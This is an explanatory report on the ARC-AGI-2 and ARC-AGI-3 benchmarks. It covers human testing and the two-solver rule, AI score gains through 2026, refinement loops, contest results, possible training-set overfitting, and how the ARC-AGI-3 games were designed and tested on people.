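Whether many hard tasks slipped in depends on how many were in the candidate pool. The LessWrong post points out that 300 or more candidates, over a fifth of the total, were rejected even though the test was lenient. If nearly all had passed, this would have suggested that the designers reliably produce puzzles people can solve. Because so many failed, the post argues, the pool must have contained plenty of tasks that only a small minority can solve, and some of these will have passed because two people who could solve them happened to be among those tested.

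An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the designers start with 1,000 tasks that 70 percent of people can solve and 400 that 10 percent can solve, and ten people try each one. The rule rejects about 294 of the hard tasks, roughly the number in the real study, and almost none of the others, so 106 hard tasks pass. If the designers then move easier tasks to the training set until 360 tasks are left for evaluation, 29 percent of those will be hard. A typical person would score about 52 percent on the evaluation set, and the designers could still truthfully report that at least two people had solved each task.

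The number of rejections doesn't prove that some tasks passed by luck. Some of the rejected tasks may have contained mistakes or had rules too obscure for anyone to find, and a task that nobody can solve doesn't pass by luck. If all 300 were like that, the rule would have worked perfectly. But a large collection of puzzles is unlikely to include hundreds that nobody can solve and hardly any that one or two people in ten can, so the post is very likely right that some tasks passed by luck, though it is much harder to say how many.

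The post also considers whether the average is low because some puzzles have two or three equally good answers, so that even a perfect solver would sometimes guess wrong. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and gives this as one reason for allowing two attempts. The second attempt solves most of the problem, since a solver who sees two possible answers can submit both. A perfect solver could then fail only on tasks with three or more defensible answers, though people who don't notice the ambiguity would still lose points on tasks with two.

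The two explanations imply different limits for AI. If people averaged around 50 percent because the tasks were ambiguous, machines would also get stuck near 50 percent. But if each task has one correct answer that many people fail to find, a machine could score far above the average person and approach 100 percent. According to the post, the second explanation is more likely.

### AI scores at launch

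In March 2025, AI systems scored far below the human average, whichever figure for it is correct. ARC Prize published these scores at launch, and the cost for o1-pro is an estimate.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 98% | 100% | $17 |
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winners | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
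| o1-pro | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 |
| DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first, solved none of the tasks. The reasoning models scored between 0 and 4 percent. The highest score, o3-preview's, is an estimate. ARC Prize had not run the model on ARC-AGI-2, so it extrapolated from the model's results on ARC-AGI-1 tasks reused in the new test. It used the same method to guess that the more expensive version of o3-preview might reach 15 to 20 percent, at thousands of dollars per task.

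Scores this low are very weak evidence of which system is better. An evaluation set has 120 tasks, so 3 percent means three or four tasks. In March, o3-mini scored 0.0 percent at high effort, and in the technical report two months later it tied for first with the newly released o3 at 3.0 percent. Chollet and colleagues advise against interpreting scores below 5 percent, which may come from noise or accidental pattern matches. By that standard, the new test could not yet rank any of the systems they listed. ARC-AGI-1 clearly separated the same two models, with 34.5 percent for o3-mini and 53.0 percent for o3 at medium effort.

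Scores still fell sharply from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. The 2020 contest winner's program fell from 17 to 1.6 percent, which is unsurprising because the designers had removed the tasks such programs could solve. o3's fall from 53 to 3 percent is more interesting because it suggests that the model's success on the older puzzles depended on their having few rules. ARC Prize had studied how reasoning systems fail and written new tasks to exploit those failures. The systems could consistently find and apply one or two global rules, but struggled when several rules interacted or when a symbol's meaning was defined only within the puzzle.

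### One AI against a crowd

The human panel's 100 percent in the top row of the launch table means that at least two of the people who tried each task solved it. An obvious objection to the comparison is that each AI system has to solve the tasks by itself. The average participant attempted 33 test grids from a pool of 1,848, so the 100 percent is not the score of any individual or fixed team. The Decoder, a technology news site, misread the figure and reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had reached 100 percent, but there was no such panel and the testers were not experts.

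The row also mixes two measures. The 98 percent for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score, as the LessWrong post points out, while the 100 percent for ARC-AGI-2 is a pooled result. The comparison makes ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people, but pooling the two private-set testers would have given 100 percent for ARC-AGI-1 too.

In March 2025, the objection made little difference, because people were far ahead of AI on any fair comparison. The launch gap between one AI system and one average person was 56 points, taking the estimated 4 percent for o3-preview. The gap is even wider if AI results are pooled as the human results were. If the six AI entries in the table had all solved different tasks, together they would have solved about 8 percent, against 100 percent for the pooled humans. The choice of human score would start to matter only once AI scores rose.

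Chollet and colleagues present the 100 percent human score as support for the claim that people can solve the tasks, not as a description of a typical person, and they call the two-solver rule a minimum bar. A benchmark needs a check like this because, when every AI system fails a task, you can't tell from the AI scores alone whether the task is hard or broken. People are unlikely to guess a whole grid correctly, so when two of them independently produce the right one, that is strong evidence that the examples contain enough information to find the answer, even when eight others failed. ARC Prize used the rule again for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

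This is a good defence of the rule, but the rule can't support a stronger claim that ARC Prize also made. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize defines progress towards general intelligence by the gap between what is "easy for humans" and what is hard for AI, and says that ARC-AGI-2 is harder for AI "while maintaining the same relative ease for humans". A task that two people in ten can solve is feasible, but few would call it easy. ARC Prize is more candid in the technical report, where it says that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought.

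The averages suggest that the new puzzles are harder for people too, even though their similarity seems to support the announcement. People in San Diego averaged 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 64.2 percent that the announcement lists for ARC-AGI-1. The online workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues needed three attempts to reach 64.2 percent and averaged 60.2 percent with two, the number allowed in San Diego. But the people in San Diego earned $5 per solution instead of nearly flat pay, and their average covers only tasks that had already passed the two-solver rule. Both differences should have raised their average, though the pressure to work quickly may have lowered it.

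ARC Prize set the threshold for its new $700,000 grand prize at 85 percent, as in 2024, so a program could score 20 points above the average San Diego participant and still not win.

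## April 2025 to December 2026: how AI caught up on ARC-AGI-2

AI systems scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025 and 95.8 percent in November 2026. They overtook the average person early in 2026, less than a year after the benchmark's launch, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model, and 54 percent for a system that the startup Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists dated scores from June onwards. The April score for GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's own figure, as listed by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A dash in the table means these sources give no cost.

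| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Tested or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | – | OpenAI |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 | ARC Prize |
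| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | ARC Prize |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, also came close to 85 percent in 2026.

The cost per task fell as scores rose. In March 2025, o3-preview was estimated to score 4 percent at about $200 per task. Around June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2 percent at its low setting for $1.68 per task, about a tenth of the $17 that ARC Prize lists for a person. Smaller models also improved. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4 percent, nearly 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.5.

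### When AI passed the average person

Poetiq announced in November 2025 that its system had beaten the human average of 60 percent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By Christmas, it reported 75 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task. Both scores came from Poetiq's own runs on the public tasks. The Gemini 3 Pro version scored the 54 percent shown in the table when ARC Prize tested it on hidden tasks. The lower score is only weak evidence that the public tasks had leaked into the models' training data, because the November system may have been a different version and, with 120 tasks, a score of 54 percent has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

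So the average person was probably still slightly ahead of AI on hidden tasks in December. IntuitionLabs reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 69 to 75 percent. Even the low end of that range is above both the 60 percent human score that ARC Prize announced at launch and the 66 percent it later gave for the public tasks, so AI most likely overtook the average person that month.

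The human testers in San Diego, however, had done only a short tutorial, while a model released in 2026 may have trained on all 1,000 public training tasks and many imitations of them. The human average is therefore a novice's score, and people would presumably do better with practice.

AI has not quite matched the human panel. A score of 95.8 percent leaves about five of 120 tasks unsolved, and at least two people solved each of those. An average person would leave about 48 unsolved. But too few tasks remain unsolved to rank the best systems. Eleven entries on ARC Prize's list score 90 percent or more, and about seven tasks separate the first from the eleventh.

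### How a refinement loop works

*ARC Prize 2025* describes refinement loops as the main theme of that year's progress. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it based on the result.

In the small puzzle where one coloured cell has to fill the grid, a model might first write a program that paints everything blue. The system runs the program on the examples, and it gets the blue pair right but the yellow and pink pairs wrong. The system passes this result back to the model, which writes a second program that finds the coloured cell and fills the grid with its colour. The new program reproduces all three example outputs, so the system runs it on the test grid and submits four green cells.

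This works because every task comes with solved examples, so the system can check a rule without the answer to the test. A wrong rule can still pass this check. For example, a program that looks for the coloured cell everywhere except at the bottom right also passes all three examples but fails the test. Poetiq's system combines several independent runs, which helps when the runs make different mistakes.

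A refinement loop can revise things other than computer code. Jeremy Berman, a runner-up for ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, used a system that revised instructions written in ordinary language. Test-time training, which won the 2024 contest, is also a refinement loop under ARC Prize's definition, because it adjusts a model's weights step by step to fit a puzzle's examples. Commercial reasoning models do something similar when they check and correct their reasoning before answering, though they don't always need to. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro found the solution with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

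Poetiq's result gives a rough idea of how much a loop can add. Its loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent without changing the model, at 38 times the cost per task.

### The offline competition: from 24 to 91 percent

Scores from the annual Kaggle contest need their own series because entrants can't use commercial models. Their programs run without internet access and, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

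In 2025, 1,455 teams took part. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03 percent on the private tasks at 20 cents per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53 percent. NVARC started from the ARChitects' 2024 method of test-time training and added a lot of generated training data. For the colour-filling puzzle, a developer could write a program that produces endless versions with other grid sizes, other colours or a second rule. The program also produces the correct answers, so a model can practise on as many puzzles as the developer's computing budget allows. NVIDIA notes that the team's model had only 4 billion parameters and outperformed far larger and more expensive models.

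A year later, the winning score was 67 points higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on the private tasks in the results of 4 December 2026, and that four teams passed the 85 percent threshold. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

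AI scores seem to follow a more lenient rule than the one in the notes with the task files, which requires every test grid in a task to be right. Chen's 91.25 percent is 109.5 of the 120 tasks, so a program must be able to earn half a point for a task with two test grids. Opus 4.8's 62.22 percent isn't a whole number of tasks either.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entrant's system of this kind in detail. It reports a best score of 87.22 percent on the contest's "public leaderboard", which uses the semi-private tasks despite its name. Several AI agents work on a task separately, each writing and testing its own programs, and a further step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The underlying model is open and has 176 billion parameters. To fit it onto four modest graphics cards, Frieder removed parts of the model and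 stored much of the rest at very low precision. He concludes that no single component explains the score. Still, better open models probably account for much of the rise since 2025, because an agent can't find a rule that its model never generates.

In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that reaching the accuracy needed for the grand prize was now mainly an engineering problem, but that efficiency still required new scientific ideas. The judgment about accuracy held up well. The one about efficiency looks wrong if efficiency means money, since Chen's program solved over 90 percent of the tasks on the contest's small budget.

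It looks better if efficiency means learning from little data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, and it solved 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. He considers the benchmark still unsaturated for systems that use neither language models nor large amounts of generated data. But Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on the 2026 public leaderboard.

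### What Gemini's colour names show

ARC Prize has doubts about what the high scores mean. Hidden tasks stop a model from scoring well by memorising answers, which was enough when models could do little except repeat what they had seen. Reasoning models can also solve tasks that differ somewhat from their training data, as long as they know the general area well. A model trained on many public and similar tasks can therefore do well on the hidden ones without having to learn much that is new, if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. ARC Prize calls this overfitting on knowledge. It believes this is happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but can't tell whether developers intend it or how much it adds to scores.

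Its main evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize had given the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or any colours, yet the model named the colours that ARC uses to display 3 and 6.

The model is unlikely to have guessed correctly by luck, since picking two different colours at random from a list of ten would get both right only once in 90 tries. The mapping can't have come from another common convention either, because 3 and 6 are yellow and cyan in the standard colour codes for computer terminals, and orange and blue on electrical resistors. The model had almost certainly learned the mapping from material about ARC and recognised the format from the digits alone.

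The model's use of the colour code is weak evidence of how it solved the tasks. The code has been public since 2019, and a model could learn it from papers or software about the puzzles without practising on any. Training on the public training tasks is also legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose. Calling a cell "green" instead of "3" doesn't reveal a task's rule either.

Training on similar tasks had not been enough for a high score before. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize still estimated its score on ARC-AGI-2 at 4 percent. If practice explains the later rise, it must have been a different kind of practice or much more of it, and one line of reasoning from one model isn't enough to establish that. A better test would be to write new tasks that people find just as hard but that use unfamiliar kinds of rules, and see how far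 AI scores fall.

The other explanation is that the models had become better at reasoning. ARC Prize partly agrees, crediting reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and calling their improvement real. Over the same period, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned a perfect score at a leading university programming contest. These results don't settle the matter, because mathematics and programming also have plenty of training material and answers that a computer can check, and ARC Prize expects AI to do well under those conditions.

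Poetiq's 23-point gain is stronger evidence. Gemini 3 Pro had the same training with and without the loop, so extra training can't explain the difference. However, Poetiq designed the loop for ARC puzzles, and the loop still needed a model with enough knowledge to propose good programs.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games support both explanations for the rise on ARC-AGI-2, practice and better reasoning. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect if its skill were specific to grid puzzles. Less than two months later, GPT-6 scored close to 100 percent on the games, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called "meaningful progress towards generalization". The software around the models also affects these scores, so neither comparison measures the models alone. Practice and better reasoning probably both contributed, but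 nobody outside the companies has the training records needed to say how much each did.

### Why matched sets are easier to prepare for

On ARC-AGI-1, nobody could tell whether systems did worse on the private tasks because the public ones had leaked or because the private ones were harder. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the evaluation sets by how hard humans found them. So if a model does much worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, the most likely reason is that it has seen the public ones before.

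But if the sets also contain the same kinds of rule, whatever helps with the public tasks will help with the hidden ones. Suppose a designer has 50 kinds of rule, such as "objects fall down" or "a shape takes the colour of its key", and each puzzle combines two of them at random. There are 1,225 possible pairs. A public set of 120 puzzles can show at most a tenth of these, so most of the hidden puzzles will use a pair that no developer has seen. But the chance that a given kind of rule is missing from all 120 public puzzles is 0.96¹²⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so developers can expect to see practically all 50 kinds. They can then generate thousands of puzzles for each of the 1,225 pairs and train a model on them, so that the model has practised everything in the hidden puzzles before it sees them.

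The real tasks are more varied than this, and the designers removed near-duplicates. The remaining tasks still share elements, and ARC Prize includes some of these on purpose, because the public training tasks are meant to demonstrate all the basic concepts a solver needs. Vakde says the training set contains every concept in the evaluation set, and lists this as one of the benchmark's attractions.

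A small drop from public to hidden scores is good evidence that a model hasn't memorised the public answers. It is no evidence that the model hasn't practised this type of task, because practice raises both scores. Poetiq expected its scores to drop less between sets on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 because the newer sets are "more tightly calibrated".

Designers could keep the sets equally hard for people and still reserve some kinds of rule for the hidden one, because human testers' success rates measure a puzzle's difficulty whatever rule it uses. But a model's public score would then no longer predict its hidden score. A model that did worse on the hidden tasks might have memorised the public answers or might be bad at learning new rules, and the two scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

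## July 2025 to March 2026: building ARC-AGI-3 and testing it on people

ARC Prize began developing ARC-AGI-3 in early 2025, around the time it released ARC-AGI-2. For the new version, ARC Prize replaced the coloured grid puzzles with games that come without instructions, and dropped the matched public and hidden sets that had made ARC-AGI-2 easier to prepare for. It also let the public try a few games eight months before the launch, which it had not done with either earlier version.

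### The 2025 preview

The foundation released three games in July 2025 and kept three more hidden for a 30-day competition. The public games were ls20, which involves pathfinding, ft09, which involves pattern matching, and vc33, in which the player adjusts the volumes of objects until they reach set heights. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), over 1,200 people had played more than 3,900 games by mid-August, and most people beat them. The foundation didn't use these results for its human baseline because it couldn't be sure that a player's first recorded game was really their first.

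The competition drew 12 entries, and the foundation ran eight of them on the hidden games. The best, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 percent and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those more often. It made no attempt to work out what a game was about. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71 percent and completed 13 levels. It kept a map of the screens it had seen and stopped trying actions that changed nothing or led in circles.

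Fluxonian, an entry that used a language model, completed only five levels but scored 8.04 percent, because the score also rewards using few moves. Fluxonian made about 12,000 moves in total and StochasticGoose about 256,000. Blind Squirrel still placed above Fluxonian because teams competed to complete the most levels, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* explains.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes the third-placed entry, also reports a test of an agent that acted at random, with at most 4,000 moves per game. The agent completed six levels of the hidden games, one more than the language-model entry. ARC Prize conceded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search" and promised to make later ones harder to complete that way.

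### From half a page to a finished game

The foundation set up its own studio to make enough games. Kamradt told the video-game newsletter Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that the studio needed eleven developers. They started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow to work with and wrote their own in Python.

Every game went through four stages. The developer first wrote a description of about half a page, which the rest of the team criticised. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play. In the third stage, outsiders who had never seen the game tried to finish it. If at least two of them did, the game could move to the last stage, where it stayed until the foundation assigned it to the public, semi-private or private set. Otherwise it went back to the developer for revision. Developers worked fastest with three or four games in progress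 at once, and they often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it.

The finished benchmark has 135 games. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize described "hundreds" of games and "thousands" of levels, which seems too high. The 25 public games have 183 levels, so 135 games of similar length would have about 1,000.

The design rules require every game to have an easy tutorial level and several mechanics. The foundation regards a game that just repeats one mechanic on a larger scale as badly designed. Later levels should be hard because they combine mechanics. In the public game bp35, for example, gravity can pull the player up or down, and clicking a green support removes it. Each rule is simple, but a player who knows both still has to plan which supports to remove, because every removal can change where gravity takes the player. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu,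 Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists 320 mechanics that players need to finish the public games, or about 13 per game.

The foundation also wanted each game to be new. As a practical check, it treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs a 200-line program but a single 200-line program can solve both, the games are too similar. This check only compares the new games with each other, so the developers presumably had to judge similarity to existing video games themselves.

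The games also seem to have grown longer than planned. On its preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation asked for games that people could pick up within a minute and play in five to ten minutes. The final rule allows about 20 minutes, though the foundation says people can solve most games in a few minutes.

### Keeping out random play

After the preview, the foundation needed a way to reject games that a player could win by luck. Its software made random moves in each candidate game, first for up to 50,000 moves and then for a million. Every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten in the million-move run.

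The software could also directly calculate how often a random player would win a level, or at least put bounds on it. To do this, it maps the level by trying every available action from the opening position and recording where each one leads. It then repeats this from the new positions, merging routes that arrive at the same place. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the limit was one win in 10,000. The odds for the first level of ls20 are exactly 1 in 355, far above the limit, but the foundation accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels.

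The two checks are about equally strict. If a random player uses 100 moves per try, a million moves give 10,000 tries. A level with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a win per try would go unbeaten about 37 percent of the time. Levels that are much easier to win by luck would almost certainly fail the million-move check.

But a level can be nearly impossible for a random player and still easy for a program that searches systematically. Suppose a level has 14 forks in a row, and a wrong turn sends the player back to the start. A random player gets through once in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, tries, so the level passes the filter. A program that records which turns failed needs at most 119 moves, even if its first guess at every fork is wrong, and it can do this without understanding the game. Blind Squirrel's map of visited screens is a more elaborate version of this method. The filter therefore makes it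 harder for a random agent to beat a language model, as one did in the preview, but it does much less to stop the methods that won the preview. The foundation relies on a scoring system that penalises extra moves to deal with those.

### 486 people in San Francisco

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had tested people in large groups, with two or three months between rounds. For ARC-AGI-3, it ran small sessions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday at a centre in San Francisco, so developers got feedback on a game much sooner. Participants were members of the public who received between $115 and $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody told them that the games were a test for AI.

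Each person had one attempt at a game. They could restart the level they were on but couldn't return to earlier ones. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30.

The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games. The median length was 7.4 minutes for all attempts, 8.1 for successful ones and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so most people who failed must have given up long before the time limit. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the pay may have encouraged people to move on.

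Some participants raced through the games, abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions as low-effort. Skipping hard games is a fairly sensible response to a flat payment per finished game, though the foundation thinks these participants misunderstood the incentives. The foundation also counted only attempts of more than 30 moves. Both rules probably removed many more failures than successes and so raised the completion rate, but the foundation doesn't say how many sessions it dropped, so the size of the increase is unknown.

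Some basic numbers differ between the foundation's documents. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, Kamradt's account of the study, which ARC Prize published on 14 April 2026, gives 458 participants. The technical report, revised six days later, gives 486, and in September ARC Prize gave about 500. The figure of 458 may leave out the excluded sessions, though nobody has confirmed this, and the difference is too small to matter much.

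The two-solver rule makes the number of testers per game more important. According to the technical report, exactly ten people tried each game. But the 414 candidate games had 2,893 attempts in total, an average of only seven each, and the public games had between 10 and 54 players. Perhaps the foundation stopped testing the worst candidates early.

### Who finished the public games

The foundation has released results for each of the 25 public games. A player counts as finishing a game only if they complete every level.

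| Game | Levels | Players | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| sc25 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| m0r0 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| vc33 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| ar25 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| cn04 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| sk48 | 8 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| re86 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 45% |
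| tn36 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| sb26 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| ft09 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| dc22 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| s5i5 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| wa30 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Kamradt reports 145 solves in 342 plays but no overall percentage. The totals work out to 42 percent. People did badly on the game lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays because it was already in the July 2025 preview. The solve rate is 45 percent without lp85, and also 45 percent if every game counts equally.

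So people typically failed to finish a game more often than they finished it, although the official human score is 100 percent. That score again measures panel solvability, and it is 100 percent because every game in the table has at least two finishers.

Finishing a whole game is a strict standard, since a player who completes eight levels out of nine counts as a failure. According to the technical report, people completed 1,614 levels on the public games. That is about 63 percent of the 2,543 levels they would have completed if all 342 players had finished. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 complained that the technical report has no analysis of how many people solve each game, and estimated from its charts that average human performance was between 40 and 80 percent. The released figures fit that range, and where they fall in it depends mostly on whether one counts games or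 levels.

In August 2025, the foundation reported that most people beat the three public games in the preview, but in the later controlled study only 16 of 33 attempts at those games succeeded. The online players had chosen to play, and some may have practised first. The developers may also have changed the games before the controlled study.

Two games, bp35 and sp80, have exactly two finishers, the minimum for inclusion. Fourteen people tried bp35. If the foundation had tested only ten of them, chosen at random, there is a 49 percent chance that both finishers would have been among the ten and the game would have qualified. People can finish bp35 without help, but its place in the benchmark depended on how many testers it happened to get. It would be more worrying if the foundation had kept adding testers to games with fewer than two finishers until a second person finished, because almost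 any solvable game would eventually pass. The documents don't explain how it decided when to stop.

### Where players got stuck

When a game failed the human test, the developers looked at how many people had completed each level. A sudden drop suggested an unclear mechanic or a level that was harder than intended. They then watched replays of that level, move by move, to see what had confused people.

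The released data show why a completion rate isn't enough for this. In cd82, eight of 11 players completed all six levels, two completed only two, and nobody stopped between those points. Kamradt concludes that the game is hard to get into but not hard overall. bp35 has the opposite pattern. Only two of its 14 players finished, but another seven completed seven or eight of the nine levels, so most players understood the game, but half failed near the end. In lf52, four players finished all ten levels, four completed nine, and three completed at most one. A developer who wanted more people to finish lf52 would have to look at both the beginning and the last level.

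Developers had to rewrite any mechanic that confused most testers, but they could keep one that confused only language models. This is a reasonable way to revise a game, but it removes obstacles for people and not for AI, which would widen the gap between them even if both had found the first drafts equally hard.

### How people work out a game

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the public games. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants first had to finish a practice game within ten minutes. They then had up to an hour for each of three games. A reminder appeared if they stopped talking for about ten seconds, and the instructions emphasised detailed commentary over speed.

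The researchers kept only successful runs, 144 in total from 64 people. The study therefore gives no completion rate, and its findings describe people who finish these games, whereas most of the San Francisco testers did not finish them.

Even these players were often confused. They said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it, and 57 times that they didn't know the goal of a level. But they rarely accepted a false rule. The researchers found only 15 cases, and the players later corrected 11 of them. Plans failed much more often, 1,002 times in total, and players recovered from 916 of those failures.

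People mostly learned while trying to win. Only 9 percent of their actions were purely to gather information, while 47 percent pursued a goal and 28 percent did both. When they wanted information, they tested a specific idea about half the time. One player of sc25 guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. In another 41 percent of cases, they had no hypothesis and wanted to see what would happen, like the player of lf52 who clicked on unfamiliar purple objects and then tried to jump over them.

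The players' understanding was often vague but good enough. In tu93, one player noticed that an enemy was following their path and planned to lure it on a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy would be. An AI agent playing the same game recorded another enemy's patrol as a list of coordinates that repeats every eight moves. Descriptions that left out such details appeared in half of the human runs and in 14 percent of 119 successful runs by language models with specialised harnesses.

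On average, people made about 91 moves between the first time a mechanic took effect and the first sign that they had understood it, compared with 24 for the language models. Some of this difference must come from the method, because people don't mention everything they notice, while the models write out their conclusions in notes and code. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did much of the labelling, though the researchers checked 100 of its judgements about when a player understood something and agreed with 97.

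The recordings also show that in about a quarter of the runs, people compared something in the game to what they knew from outside it, which qualifies the claim that the games need only Core Knowledge. One player of bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. The models made such comparisons about as often, relating lf52 to peg solitaire and ft09 to Lights Out, an old electronic puzzle. A game may not require this knowledge, but an adult who has played many video games still has a head start over someone who knows only the basic concepts on the foundation's list.

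### Why the hidden games are different

Because the foundation suspected that AI models had mastered the grid puzzles partly by practising on similar ones, it deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games different from the public ones. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap, and the foundation's technical report describes them as "significantly more difficult" for both people and AI. The foundation also published far fewer examples. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Lukas Donkers, the first developer the foundation hired for the project, told Push to Talk that training on the public games probably wouldn't help with the hidden ones because they are "too unique and dissimilar".

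This makes the hidden games harder to prepare for, but also makes differences between public and hidden scores harder to interpret. A model might do worse on the hidden games simply because they are harder, an explanation that the matched sets of ARC-AGI-2 had largely ruled out. The foundation could have avoided this problem by changing only the mechanics and keeping the sets equally hard for people.

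The human results are also harder to use, because the completion rate of 42 to 45 percent comes entirely from the public games, while official AI scores come from the hidden ones. If the hidden games are significantly harder for people, a typical tester would finish fewer of them. But Kamradt writes that, across the whole benchmark, at least five out of about ten people typically finished each game. That many people finished 16 of the 25 public games, and if the hidden games have similar results, the two sets are about equally hard for people. The foundation's technical report and testing policy conflict on which games are harder. The foundation could resolve this by publishing completion rates for the hidden games, which would reveal nothing about how to play them.

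## March and April 2026: under 1 percent against 100, and how the score was computed

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 with the claim that people score 100 percent and frontier AI scores 0.26 percent. The 0.26 percent was GPT-5.4's score on the 55 semi-private games. *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.25 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. Gemini's score was the highest of the four, which made the gap at launch 99.63 points.

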